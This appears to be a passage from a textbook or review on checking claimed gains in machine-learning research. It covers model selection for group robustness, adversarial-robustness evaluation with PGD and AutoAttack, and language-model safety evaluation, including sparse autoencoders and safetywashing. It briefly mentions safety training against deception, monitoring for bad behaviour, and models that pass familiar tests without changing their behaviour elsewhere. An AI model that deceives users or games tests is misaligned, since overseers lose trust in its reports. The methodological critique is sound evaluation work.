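JTT trains without group labels, but Liu and colleagues used group labels to choose its hyperparameters. They disclose this and also report results for hyperparameters chosen by average validation accuracy. With that change, JTT's worst-group accuracy fell from 86.7% to 62.5% on Waterbirds and from 81.1% to 40.6% on CelebA, both below the paper's own ERM scores. Learning from Failure, which also trains without group labels, fell from 78.0% to 44.1% on Waterbirds and from 77.2% to 24.4% on CelebA.

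Average accuracy is a poor guide because the worst group hardly affects it. If accuracy on blond men dropped from 80% to 40%, average accuracy on CelebA would drop by only about a third of a point, which a tiny improvement on everyone else would offset.

Idrissi and colleagues measured the same effect for all seven methods. The table gives worst-group accuracy averaged over the four datasets.

| Method | Selected by worst-group accuracy | Selected by average accuracy |
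|---|---|---|
| ERM | 73.5% | 57.9% |
| JTT | 74.1% | 54.4% |
| Reweighted classes | 76.2% | 63.1% |
| Subsampled classes | 69.6% | 45.2% |
| Reweighted groups | 78.4% | 61.2% |
| Subsampled groups | 78.8% | 68.4% |
| Group DRO | 80.5% | 65.6% |

ERM with group labels used only for selection (73.5%) did better than group DRO with group labels used only for training (65.6%). Changing the selection rule also moved JTT below ERM and moved group subsampling above group DRO. If JTT were selected with group labels and ERM without them, most of JTT's apparent gain would come from the labels rather than the algorithm.

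Labelling a validation set still takes much less work than labelling all the training data. Liu and colleagues found that JTT kept its accuracy on Waterbirds with only 119 validation images, although accuracy fell to 76.0% with half that number. On CelebA, 993 faces were enough. The larger practical difficulty is knowing which groups to label. A hospital that hasn't noticed that its X-ray model relies on chest drains won't know to check the model's accuracy on patients without them.

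In a 2025 paper, Park and colleagues still chose every method's hyperparameters and checkpoint by worst-group accuracy, including for methods designed to work without group labels. All the methods were selected using the same labels, but as with oracle selection, a user without those labels can't expect the published scores.

### Selecting without group labels

Yang and colleagues found that choosing the model with the highest accuracy on its worst class worked surprisingly well. This rule needs only class labels. In CelebA, blond men are 0.85% of all training faces but 5.7% of the blond ones, so they affect the accuracy of the blond class nearly seven times as much as they affect average accuracy. This may help explain why the rule can work. But blond men are still a small share of the class, so a model could do well on blond faces overall while failing on blond men.

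Tsirigotis and colleagues instead guess the groups with a deliberately simple model:

1. Take a network pretrained without the task's labels, freeze it, and train only a linear classifier on top. This classifier tends to rely on the easy cue.
2. Sort the validation examples by their true label and the classifier's prediction. With two classes, this makes four cells. A waterbird that the classifier calls a landbird probably has land behind it.
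3. Choose the model with the best average accuracy over the cells, or the best accuracy in its worst cell.

They used the same guesses in training, where a correction to the network's outputs discounts what the simple model could already predict. Without any group labels, the combined method reached 86.1% on Waterbirds and 86.5% on CelebA. LC, a similar method that uses group labels for selection, scored 90.5% and 88.1%. Most of the loss from giving up the labels therefore seems avoidable on these two datasets, although the CelebA result had a standard deviation of 3.7 points over five seeds. These scores also reflect the new training method and, on CelebA, different pretraining, so they don't isolate the effect of the selection rule.

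A separate test on CIFAR-10 images with added corruptions comes closer to doing that. Across many hyperparameter settings, the correlation between the rule's validation score and group-balanced test accuracy was 0.82. The correlation fell to 0.69 when the simple model was an ordinary network trained with labels throughout. Such a network can fit its training data completely and stop making the informative mistakes, and the rule then reduces to ordinary validation accuracy.

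### Noise in the score of a small group

At the training set's rate, about 170 of the 19,962 faces in CelebA's test set would be blond men. With 180 images and an accuracy of 88%, the standard error is 2.4 points, so the 95% interval extends about 4.7 points either way, which is more than many claimed gains. SCER's lead over early-stopped group DRO on CelebA was 1.3 points, or just over two images in 180.

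A paired comparison is more precise, but not precise enough to show whether a gap of this size is real. If the two models disagreed on 5% of the 180 images, the difference in their accuracy would have a standard error of 1.7 points. Extra training seeds don't reduce this part of the error. Park and colleagues report 91.9 ± 0.3 for SCER, where the 0.3 covers only variation between seeds.

Worst-group accuracy tends to come out too low because it is the lowest of several noisy scores. Suppose a model's true accuracy is 88% in each of four groups, and each group has 180 test images. The expected lowest of four independent draws is 1.03 standard errors below the mean, so the model's expected worst-group accuracy is about 85.5%. With 16 such groups, it would be 83.7%. CivilComments also has 16 groups, but they overlap and differ in size, so its bias will differ.

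The bias is small when one group is far worse than the rest, because that group will almost always have the lowest score. The bias therefore differs between methods. If ERM's true accuracy is 75% in one group and 95% in the other three, its expected worst-group score is close to 75%. A new method that brings all four groups to 88% has a true gain of 13 points, but the expected reported gain is about 10.5, because noise lowers the new method's worst-group score more than ERM's.

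Researchers can remove the downward bias by identifying the worst group on validation data and reporting that group's accuracy on the test set. The result may be too high if they pick the wrong group, so they should publish every group's score and size. Averaging each group's accuracy over the seeds before taking the minimum removes only the part of the bias that comes from training.

### Decision trees on tabular data

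Banks and hospitals often use tabular data, with one row per person and columns for facts such as age and income, but image and text benchmarks don't include it. Gardner, Popović and Schmidt (2022), in *Subgroup Robustness Grows On Trees*, tested 17 kinds of model on eight tabular datasets, with subjects including income, diabetes and criminal reoffending. They divided each dataset into four groups by two attributes, usually race and sex, and trained more than 340,000 model configurations. When one of the best models had a setting at the edge of its search range, they extended the range.

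Ensembles of decision trees, such as XGBoost, matched or beat group DRO and the other robustness and fairness methods, even though their training did not refer to groups. On three of the four largest datasets, XGBoost was significantly better than group DRO in both overall and worst-group accuracy. Another method had the highest worst-group accuracy on two datasets, but neither lead was statistically significant. Trees also trained much faster. On the largest dataset, 12,000 XGBoost configurations took one day on a single processor, while 3,250 runs of one robust method took 58 days on a graphics processor.

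Choosing a model was easier here too. Overall and worst-group accuracy had a median correlation of 0.87, so choosing by overall accuracy usually gave a good worst-group score. This is probably because these groups depend only on attributes such as race and sex, whereas the groups in Waterbirds and CelebA also depend on the label. A model that relies on a misleading cue misclassifies nearly everyone in a group like "blond men", but in a group with both labels, the cue gives the right label for some people.

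Selecting models by a specialized robustness score could lower worst-group accuracy. Some robust methods minimize the average loss on the share of examples they predict worst. When Gardner and colleagues selected models by that loss, the worst-group accuracy of group DRO and a related method dropped significantly, while the tree-based models selected this way stayed close to the most accurate ones.

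The experiment can't separate the effect of the training objective from that of the model type, because the robust methods need a model whose output changes smoothly with its weights, and all of them ran on simple neural networks. Gardner and colleagues accept that other networks or settings might match the trees. Until someone shows that, a paper that claims a subgroup gain on tabular data needs a tuned tree ensemble among its baselines, not just an ERM neural network.

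## Checking gains in robustness to adversarial inputs

To test robustness to attacks, a program searches for small changes to ordinary test images that make the model fail, so each model is tested on different images rather than a fixed set. The score therefore depends on the search as well as the model, and a new defence can seem to gain several points because the search missed changes that would have made the model fail.

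### Adversarial training

The standard defence for image classifiers is adversarial training, which repeats two steps:

1. For each training image, search for a change within the stated limit that makes the network's loss as large as possible.
2. Adjust the network's weights to reduce the loss on the changed images.

In symbols, the program looks for the weights θ that minimize

Σ max ℓ(f_θ(xᵢ + δ), yᵢ),

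where f_θ is the network, ℓ is the loss, xᵢ and yᵢ are an image and its label, and the maximum is over every permitted change δ. On CIFAR-10, the usual limit lets each pixel change by up to 8/255 of its range.

The usual search is projected gradient descent (PGD). It starts from a random permitted change and works out whether raising or lowering each pixel would increase the loss. It then moves each pixel a small amount in that direction, typically 2/255, and trims any change that exceeds the limit. Ten steps per image are common. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) report in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* that ten steps make each round of training take nine times as much computation.

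### Why a measured score is only an upper bound

Researchers also use attacks such as PGD to score the finished network. If the attack finds a damaging change, the network is not robust on that image. If it finds none, a damaging change may still exist. Let A be the true robust accuracy and s the share of images on which the attack missed a damaging change. The measured accuracy is A + s, and

measured gain = (A_new − A_old) + (s_new − s_old).

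A stronger attack can only lower s. The second bracket is zero if the attack misses equally often on both networks, but the attack may miss more often on the network with the new defence if that defence happens to obstruct it without making the network more robust.

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks*, trace many inflated robustness scores to PGD's fixed step size and to cross-entropy, the loss it usually tries to increase. Suppose a network chooses between two classes and gives the right one a score five higher than the other. That corresponds to a probability of 99.3%, and the loss still has a slope for the attack to follow. Multiplying both scores by 100 would leave the network's decisions the same but give the wrong class a probability of e⁻⁵⁰⁰. Single-precision arithmetic rounds that to zero, so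 the slope disappears and PGD has no direction to move in. On one published CIFAR-10 network, nearly all the slopes were zero, and dividing the network's scores by a constant let PGD find many more damaging changes.

### Standardized attacks

Croce and Hein combined four attacks into AutoAttack, which users don't have to tune. Two are versions of PGD that begin with large steps and halve them when progress slows. One uses cross-entropy, and the other uses a loss that stays the same when all the scores are multiplied by a constant. The third searches for the smallest change that alters the network's decision. The fourth uses only the network's outputs, so vanishing gradients don't affect it. An image counts as correctly classified only if the network still classifies it correctly under all four attacks.

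Researchers ran AutoAttack on more than 50 networks from 35 papers. Robust accuracy was lower than the published figure in all but two cases, and for 13 networks it was more than 10 percentage points lower. Some defences had almost no effect. RobustBench, a public leaderboard that scores defences with AutoAttack, lists four networks from 2019 and 2020 papers with robust accuracies below 2%, compared with 0% for an ordinary network.

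A weak attack can also hide a loss of robustness caused by a new technique. *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* (Pang, Yang and colleagues, 2020) tested a proposal to stop the attack early when generating training images. In one version, ordinary accuracy rose from 82.5% to 86.6%, while robust accuracy hardly changed against ten-step PGD (53.6% to 53.2%) but fell against the stronger AutoAttack (48.5% to 46.0%).

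Croce and Hein describe AutoAttack as a minimum test because an attack designed for a particular defence may be more effective. RobustBench therefore also lists the lowest robust accuracy anyone has established for each network. The table shows four entries whose developers added a component to an existing robust network. MeanSparse suppresses small variations in a network's internal features, and the neural ODE block processes features with a differential equation.

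| Added component | Original network | With component, AutoAttack | With component, lowest known |
|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse, leading CIFAR-10 network | 73.7% | 75.3% | 73.1% |
| MeanSparse, another CIFAR-10 network | 71.1% | 72.1% | 68.9% |
| MeanSparse, leading CIFAR-100 network | 42.7% | 44.8% | 42.3% |
| Neural ODE block, CIFAR-10 network | 66.6% | 71.3% | 64.2% |

AutoAttack showed four gains of 1.0 to 4.7 points, but all four became losses of 0.4 to 2.4 points under stronger attacks. For MeanSparse, the stronger attack used an approximation of the added component to calculate gradients. For the neural ODE block, it also tried input changes designed to fool the original network. The original networks' scores are upper bounds too, so the true losses could be different, but the claimed gains no longer have any support. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, July 2026) still gives one of the higher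 figures, 75.28%, as the robust accuracy of the best CIFAR-10 model.

### Robust overfitting and early stopping

Ordinary networks seldom get worse with longer training, so researchers often train them for as long as they can. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, found that doing this in adversarial training makes networks much less robust on test images. They repeated the original CIFAR-10 experiment, which lowers the learning rate after 100 and 150 passes through the data. Soon after the first reduction, the robust error (100% minus robust accuracy) on test images reached a low of 43.2%. In what they call robust overfitting, the network then kept improving on attacked training images while its error on attacked test images rose to 51.4%.

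The same thing happened on three other datasets, including SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. It also happened when the limit applied to the overall size of the change instead of the change to each pixel. The table gives robust error at the best checkpoint and at the end of training.

| Dataset | Pixel limit, best | Pixel limit, end | Overall limit, best | Overall limit, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
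| SVHN | 39.0% | 45.6% | 25.2% | 26.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 43.2% | 51.4% | 28.4% | 31.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | 71.9% | 78.6% | 56.8% | 62.5% |
| ImageNet | 62.7% | 85.5% | 63.0% | 94.8% |

A comparison between two methods can therefore depend on which checkpoint each paper reports. TRADES, a 2019 method that balances ordinary and robust accuracy in its training objective, had a published robust error of 43.4%. Its developers had stopped training early, and the result looked like a large advance on plain adversarial training. When Rice and colleagues ran TRADES, its error was 44.1% at the best checkpoint and 50.6% at the last. Plain adversarial training had errors of 43.2% and 51.4%. Comparing the best TRADES checkpoint with the last plain one gives TRADES a lead of 7.3 points. When both methods use the same kind of checkpoint, the difference is less than one point, with plain training ahead at the best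 checkpoint and TRADES ahead at the last. Rice and colleagues conclude that early stopping lets plain adversarial training match virtually all the later algorithms.

They had chosen these best checkpoints by their test error, which is a form of selection on the test set. To see whether the benefit depended on that, they trained a smaller network with 1,000 of the CIFAR-10 training images held out for validation. The checkpoint chosen on those images had a robust test error of 46.9%, only 0.2 points above the 46.7% of the best checkpoint on the test set. A sample of 1,000 images gives a rough estimate of any one checkpoint's error, but it is enough to detect a rise of several points, particularly because every checkpoint is evaluated on the same images.

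Rice and colleagues also tried to prevent the overfitting without stopping early. They tuned two penalties on large weights and two kinds of data augmentation, but the final error was between 48.8% and 55.2%, worse than early stopping in every case. Combining these remedies with early stopping added little. Only extra data made a clear difference. Adding 500,000 unlabelled images, with labels guessed by an ordinary classifier, cut the best checkpoint's error by 6.5 points, from 46.7% to 40.2%. Both checkpoints were chosen on the test set, so the comparison is fair. Early stopping was still necessary with the extra data, because the error varied widely from one pass to the next and averaged 47.1% at the end.

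### Weight decay and other basic settings

Early stopping doesn't fully explain why plain adversarial training caught up. Pang and colleagues noticed that TRADES had already used early stopping, and that even without early stopping, Rice and colleagues' plain networks did far better than the original plain networks. Pang and colleagues compared the basic settings in 21 papers on adversarial training and found little agreement. Training lasted from 30 to 300 passes over the data, and batch sizes ranged from 32 to 256. Four papers used a weight decay of 0.0001, nine used 0.0002 and eight used 0.0005.

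These differences affect robust accuracy more than ordinary accuracy. Pang and colleagues trained the same network with all three weight decays. Ordinary accuracy stayed between 85.9% and 86.1%, so a researcher watching only that number would see no reason to tune weight decay. From the lowest weight decay to the highest, robust accuracy rose from 49.5% to 56.6% against ten-step PGD and from 46.4% to 52.2% against AutoAttack.

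They then retrained TRADES. With the other listed settings equal, the robust accuracies under AutoAttack were:

| Method | Weight decay 0.0002 | Weight decay 0.0005 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | 48.7% | 52.2% |
| TRADES | 50.9% | 53.8% |

TRADES scores 2.2 or 1.6 points higher than plain adversarial training when both use the same weight decay. But plain adversarial training scores 1.3 points higher when it uses 0.0005 and TRADES uses 0.0002, the value in its original code. Pang and colleagues report that the Rice and TRADES papers used these values. Rice's finding that plain adversarial training had caught up with TRADES is therefore probably due in part to a better-tuned baseline, whereas the usual problem is a poorly tuned one.

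Pang and colleagues report these results without error bars. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) gives a standard deviation of 0.54 points over three seeds for plain adversarial training of a smaller network under AutoAttack. If the larger network varies as much, the difference between two single runs has a standard error of about 0.8 points, and a lead of 1.6 points is only modest evidence of a real advantage. But TRADES also led at both weight decays on a wider network, by 2.2 and 1.0 points. TRADES probably has an advantage of one or two points, much less than the original comparison suggested.

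### Algorithms, data and compute

Results for one network, WideResNet-34-10 (named for its depth and width), give a rough idea of where later gains came from. The second and third scores below are from Pang and colleagues, and the others are from RobustBench. All the scores use AutoAttack.

| Training | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training, original 2018 entry | 44.0% |
| Plain adversarial training, better settings and early stopping | 52.2% |
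| TRADES, same settings | 53.8% |
| Best method using only CIFAR-10 images (2022) | 58.0% |
| Best method using extra real images (2021) | 62.8% |

Better settings and a better stopping point account for about eight points without a new method. New methods added at most about six more. That figure probably overstates their contribution, because it compares the best of many entries with one plain baseline, which might also improve with the newer methods' augmentation and longer tuning.

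Extra data brought larger gains in a more direct comparison. RobustBench lists two versions of a larger network, WideResNet-70-16, from the 2020 paper *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples*. Robust accuracy was 57.1% when the network was trained without extra images and 65.9% when it was trained with them. Network size also mattered, as the much smaller WideResNet-28-10 from the same paper reached 62.8% with extra images, three points below the larger network.

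Researchers have since replaced the extra real images with generated ones, and the quality of these images seems to matter as much as their number. In a 2021 entry, a WideResNet-28-10 trained on 100 million generated images reached 63.4%. In a 2023 entry, the same network trained on 20 million images from a better generator reached 67.3%, although other parts of the training may also have changed. In a 2024 entry, the same network reached 67.7% with 20 million generated images and a new loss function. This gain of 0.4 points is smaller than the variation between seeds reported above.

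The leading CIFAR-10 network, by Bartoldson and colleagues, has a robust accuracy of 73.7%, more than 20 points above the original TRADES entry (53.1%). It uses the TRADES loss from 2019 and ordinary ten-step PGD, but the network is very large and was trained on 300 million generated images mixed with the original ones. The gain therefore comes mainly from data, network size and compute, and to a lesser extent from better settings and weight averaging during training.

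Data and compute are hard to separate because every additional image takes time to process. Bartoldson and colleagues trained networks of several sizes on datasets of different sizes and qualities, then fitted the formula

L = A/Nᵅ + B/Dᵝ + E,

where L is the loss, N is the number of weights in the network and D is the number of training images. B and E depend on how realistic the generated images are, and the other constants come from the fit. The formula indicated that the previous leader, at 70.7%, was too large for its compute budget. They trained a network less than a third of its size on more images with the same compute, and it reached 71.6%. This 0.9-point gain came from dividing the budget differently. The further two points of the leading network required a larger budget. *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness* also notes that the best networks are often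 very large and come from industrial laboratories with a lot of computing power.

Ordinary accuracy also rose, from 87.1% for the original 2018 network to 93.7% for the current leader. However, when Bunzel compared 96 CIFAR-10 networks trained to resist pixel changes with ordinary networks of the same or a similar design, the robust networks' ordinary accuracy was 7.6 points lower on average.

### The leaderboard in 2025 and 2026

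In April 2026, RobustBench's CIFAR-10 table for the 8/255 pixel limit had no entry newer than 2024, and Bartoldson and colleagues' network was still first. The top score on RobustBench's CIFAR-100 table, 42.7%, dated from 2023. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (June 2026) lists the same two leaders. The lack of new entries doesn't prove that progress has stopped, since researchers may publish results without submitting their networks.

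Scores from outside the leaderboard may not be comparable with those on it, however. To save time, *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* tested every network on a fixed quarter of the test images and left out one of AutoAttack's four attacks. Its scores were about 0.5 points higher than RobustBench's, even for existing networks. Comparing a new method's score from this smaller test with an old method's leaderboard score would therefore overstate the gain by about half a point.

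Bartoldson and colleagues doubt that scaling up further will solve the problem. Their formula predicts that robust accuracy will level off near 90% even with unlimited, perfectly realistic images. They suspected that some attacked images no longer match their labels, so three members of the team and the language model GPT-4 classified the 2,629 attacked images that the leading network got wrong. They judged 727 of these invalid because no object was recognizable or the image now seemed to show something else. If people classified all the remaining test images correctly, the three team members' average accuracy on the full attacked test set would be 90.5%.

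Removing the invalid images raises the leading network's robust accuracy from 73.7% to 79.5%. This corrected score isn't suitable for ranking networks, because only images that the leading network had failed on could be removed. A fair comparison would need people to check every network's attacked images, including those the network classified correctly.

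## Checking safety results for language models

Some safety methods change how a language model behaves, for example by training it to refuse harmful requests or to stop deceiving its users. Others monitor the model's text or internal activity to try to detect bad behaviour. Papers on both usually report an improved score, and anything that can inflate a score on images or mathematics can inflate these scores too. Many safety scores have the further weakness that they rise whenever a model becomes more capable overall.

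### Baselines for a safety claim

A new training method should first beat a plain prompt. If telling a model to admit uncertainty reduces overconfident answers as much as retraining it does, the retraining is unnecessary. The next comparison is with ordinary fine-tuning on examples of the desired behaviour, because new methods often use such examples too, and the examples may account for most of the gain.

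The natural baseline for a monitoring method is a linear classifier on the model's activations, the numbers the network computes internally as it processes a text. The classifier multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds up the results and flags the text if the total passes a threshold. It needs some labelled examples and very little computation.

A more capable model without the method is also a useful baseline. If it scores just as well, the method may still help the weaker model, but the score isn't evidence of progress specific to safety.

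Some defences reported as strong failed when researchers adapted the tests to them, so beating every baseline on a fixed test doesn't show that a method will stop a determined attacker. Results from small tests also need the exact intervals described earlier, because ten runs without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of up to 31%.

### Sparse autoencoders in AxBench

Sparse autoencoders are the best-documented case of a safety tool meeting these baselines. A single activation in a language model usually helps to represent many unrelated concepts, so the raw numbers are hard to interpret. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites them in a more readable form. It approximates a list of activations x as

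x ≈ b + Σ z_f · d_f,

where d_f is a learned direction for feature f, z_f is how strongly that feature is active, and b is a constant. Its training penalizes both the error in this approximation and the number of active features, so each piece of text activates only a few of the many thousands available. Many features respond to one recognizable subject, such as baseball. A researcher can then monitor the model by reading z_f, or steer it towards the subject by adding a multiple of d_f to the activations.

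Wu, Arora and colleagues (*AxBench*, 2025) compared this approach with simpler ones at two layers in each of two sizes of the language model Gemma 2. They took 500 concepts per layer from the published labels of existing sparse-autoencoder features. To train the methods that learn from labelled data, they generated 144 examples per concept, half with the concept and half without.

The detection test measured AUC, the chance that a method gives a higher score to a random text containing the concept than to one without it. Guessing gives 0.5. In the steering test, the model answered ten ordinary instructions while a method pushed it towards the concept. A second language model gave each answer three grades of 0, 1 or 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three grades, so an answer with a 0 on any of them scores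 0 overall. For steering methods that add a direction to the activations, the team tried 14 strengths, chose the best one on five instructions and scored it on the other five.

| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Fine-tuning with LoRA | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder, published labels | 0.695 | 0.165 |
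| Sparse autoencoder, features chosen on training data | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear classifier | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | not tested |

LoRA trains a small set of added weights. ReFT-r1, the team's own proposal, learns one direction for both detection and steering. Difference in means takes the average activations on texts with the concept and subtracts the average on texts without it.

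Prompting steered more than five times as well as the sparse autoencoder. Noise can't explain the difference, since the average of 500 scores between 0 and 2 has a standard error of at most 0.045. The detection result is less one-sided, because the autoencoder's AUC rose from 0.695 to 0.917 when the team used the training data to choose the best feature for each concept. Most of the deficit therefore came from badly labelled features. But counting words did about as well, which suggests that many of the concepts were easy to spot from vocabulary.

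The linear classifier was among the best methods for detection but among the worst for steering, so a paper can't use one baseline for claims about both.

### Replies in favour of sparse autoencoders

Wu and colleagues accept that poor labels were partly to blame. An automatic process labeled each feature by describing the texts that activate it, but a feature that responds to a subject may have little influence on what the model writes. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) therefore selected features by their effect on the model's output. They amplified each feature while the model processed the neutral prompt "In my experience," and checked whether the words associated with that feature became more likely to come next. They discarded features with little effect and repeated the AxBench steering test on the larger Gemma model.

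| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder, as AxBench reported it | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| Sparse autoencoder, re-run without the filter | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| Sparse autoencoder, strictest filter | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| ReFT-r1, from AxBench | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| LoRA, from AxBench | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| Prompt, from AxBench | 1.075 | 1.072 |

Arad and colleagues report a two- to threefold improvement, which is correct relative to the AxBench figures. Relative to their own unfiltered run, the filter multiplied the score by 1.9 at layer 20 and by 1.2 at layer 31. At layer 31, three quarters of the apparent gain over AxBench was present before filtering. They suggest that the unfiltered score differed from the AxBench figure because of a different sample of instructions or an unstable language-model judge.

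The filter also removes concepts from the test, so the filtered score averages over only the concepts whose features steer well, while the scores for LoRA and ReFT-r1 cover all the concepts. A fair comparison would score every method on the concepts that remain after filtering. The result does show that someone who can choose among features will steer better by first checking each feature's effect on the output.

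In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) replaced the automatic labels with human ones. They ran posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums through the larger Gemma model and looked for features that were active on posts with a particular user-assigned tag, such as "baseball". For each forum they kept up to 50 feature-tag matches, after removing rare tags and features with little effect on the output. They developed the procedure on one layer and seven forums, so the other layer and the remaining four forums were a held-out test.

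On several forums, steering with these features scored about as well as LoRA had in AxBench. Prompting was still better overall, but steering closed most of the gap on the grade for including the concept. This is good evidence that sparse autoencoders contain more useful features than the AxBench average implied.

The result is weaker evidence that sparse autoencoders match fine-tuning, because Jørgensen and Hansen compared the autoencoders' scores with the published LoRA score without training LoRA on the new concepts. Prompting also scored higher on these concepts than on the AxBench ones, probably because the labels were simpler, and LoRA might have improved for the same reason. They also ran a larger search, with 20 strengths and 20 instructions per feature, compared with 14 strengths and 10 instructions in AxBench. The paper's title says that sparse autoencoders can outperform simple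 baselines, but Jørgensen and Hansen conclude only that the autoencoders perform on a par with LoRA. They call feature steering "controlled damage" and consider it more useful for research than in products.

The replies also disagree about what helps. Arad proposed only filtering features by their effect on the output, but removing that step changed Jørgensen and Hansen's results only modestly. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that choosing features by the highest statistical scores alone works poorly, and that adding closely related features can help.

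Even a well-chosen feature needs its own steering strength, which normally takes several trial runs to find. In *Look Before You Steer*, Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026) tried to predict from the autoencoder's weights alone which features would need a high strength. The predictions were better than chance but far from reliable, with an AUC of 0.61 to 0.82. Prompts have no steering strength to tune, so a comparison of steering with prompting should count these trials in steering's tuning budget.

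### Adding a new method to a set of tuned baselines

A monitoring tool that is worse on average may still be worth having if it is better in some cases and the user can tell which. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) designed a test for this in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* They collected 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as whether a headline appeared on a front page, and trained classifiers on the activations of the larger Gemma 2 model. The baselines were logistic regression (a standard linear classifier), logistic regression on compressed inputs, nearest neighbours, XGBoost and a small neural network, each with ten hyperparameter settings.

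The new method selected the 16 or 128 sparse-autoencoder features that differed most between the two classes and fitted a logistic regression to them. The comparison then had three steps:

1. For each task, choose the baseline with the highest validation AUC and record its test AUC.
2. Add the sparse-autoencoder classifiers to the candidates and choose again by validation AUC.
3. Compare the two test scores, averaged over all the tasks.

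With up to 1,024 training examples per task, a sparse-autoencoder classifier scored best on the validation data for 14 of the 113 tasks. Choosing it for those tasks slightly lowered the average test score, which can happen when a classifier scores best on validation data by chance. Choosing by test score instead would have led to reported gains on some of these tasks and no reported losses.

Kantamneni and colleagues expected sparse autoencoders to help most when data are poor, because features that match human concepts should be easier to learn from. So they repeated the test with as few as two training examples, and with one class making up as little as 5% of the data. Sparse autoencoders did not improve results on average in either case. The team also flipped up to half of the training labels. The validation labels were then wrong too, so the team could not use them to choose between classifiers.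 Instead, it compared one sparse-autoencoder classifier directly with logistic regression and found that it did no better.

It often did worse on data unlike the training data. One feature detected the phrase "living room" in English with an AUC of 0.99, but its AUC fell to 0.64 when the team translated the texts into French, because it responded to the English phrase more than to the concept.

Researchers at Anthropic had earlier found a small advantage for sparse autoencoders, and Kantamneni and colleagues looked for the reason. The Anthropic classifiers used each feature's highest value anywhere in the text, while Kantamneni and colleagues had used only the value at the final word or word fragment. Switching to the highest value raised the share of tasks that sparse autoencoders won from 2.2% to 19.6%. The share fell to 8.7% when the team made a comparable improvement to the baseline by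 letting it learn which parts of the text to use, so more than half of the new wins had come from comparison with a baseline that used less of the text.

One result does favour sparse autoencoders. A single feature appeared to respond to ungrammatical sentences, and its output often differed from the labels of CoLA, the grammar test mentioned earlier. Three language models voted on 1,000 of the sentences, and the result differed from the label for a quarter of them. Logistic regression could also find suspicious labels, but the single feature was considerably more accurate on the sentences whose labels seemed wrong. The team had chosen this feature for its behaviour on the same dataset, and the corrected labels came from language models, so the advantage needs confirming on other data.

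The baselines had a wider choice of classifiers than the sparse autoencoders, which used only logistic regression. Kantamneni and colleagues acknowledge that more work on the sparse-autoencoder methods might change the result, and they don't reject the approach as a whole. They also did not test the task of finding patterns that nobody has labelled.

### Safety scores that follow general capability

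In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) asked how much of a safety score would come from ordinary improvement in the model. They collected the results of 26 chat models on 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning, then calculated the weighted combination of test scores that varied most across the models. This combination, the first principal component, accounted for 71% of the variation, and they used each model's value on it as its capability score.

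They then measured the rank correlation between capability and each safety test. Suppose five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 on capability and 2, 1, 3, 5, 4 on safety. The squared differences in rank add up to 4, and the correlation is

1 − 6 × 4 / (5 × (5² − 1)) = 0.8.

Developers often present MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena as measures of alignment with human preferences. MT-Bench is a set of 80 conversations graded by a language model, and in Chatbot Arena people vote for the better of two anonymous answers. MT-Bench scores had a correlation of 0.79 with general capability, and Chatbot Arena scores had a correlation of 0.62. Pairs of ordinary capability tests had an average correlation of 0.68, so by this measure the two alignment tests were hardly distinguishable from capability tests. Ren and colleagues call it "safetywashing" when such general improvements are presented as progress on safety.

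The Chatbot Arena correlation is a rough estimate because it is based on only 26 models. If the models were independent, its 95% interval would run from about 0.3 to 0.8, which includes values below the 0.4 that Ren and colleagues treat as low. Many of the models come from the same families, so the estimate is even less certain.

A high correlation between safety scores and capability doesn't show that any particular safety method failed. To test a method, a researcher can plot safety against capability for models that don't use it, then see how far above the trend a model that does use it lies. Effective robustness makes the same kind of comparison for accuracy on new data. A low correlation isn't enough to show that a safety test is valid, since a meaningless test would also be unrelated to capability.

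Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance*, found a similar link between task performance and robustness to changes in the prompt. They ran nine models on 100 questions from each of six datasets, using 24 versions of each prompt, which differed in wording, examples, randomness or added noise. A model counted as robust on a question only if it gave equivalent answers to all 24 versions. Average performance explained 92.4% of the variation in this measure.

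They conclude that a model becomes robust once it masters a task, and that researchers may not need to work on robustness separately. Ren and colleagues would instead conclude from the same correlation that a robustness gain is a separate achievement only if it exceeds what better performance would bring.

Part of the correlation is automatic, because a model that is right every time must also be consistent. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues try to allow for this by calculating how often a model would answer all 24 versions correctly if its errors were random. On film reviews, the models were 95% to 97% accurate and 81% to 94% consistent, while random errors would give only 33% to 54%. But errors are rarely random. A model tends to fail repeatedly on the same hard questions, so it can beat this baseline without being especially robust.

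The correlation also combines easy datasets with hard ones, which can hide differences between models on the same task. On a reading test, two versions of the open model gpt-oss differed by one point in performance, but the larger was consistent on 78% of the questions and the smaller on 56%. With 100 questions each, the 22-point gap is more than three standard errors. A user choosing between those models would need to measure robustness directly. The experiments also left out closed models and deliberate attacks, so the conclusion doesn't extend to resistance to misuse.

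### Testing safety training on new situations

Training can teach a model to pass a familiar test without changing how it behaves elsewhere. Evaluators can address this by scoring the model on situations that differ from the training data, which raises the problems of domain generalization again.

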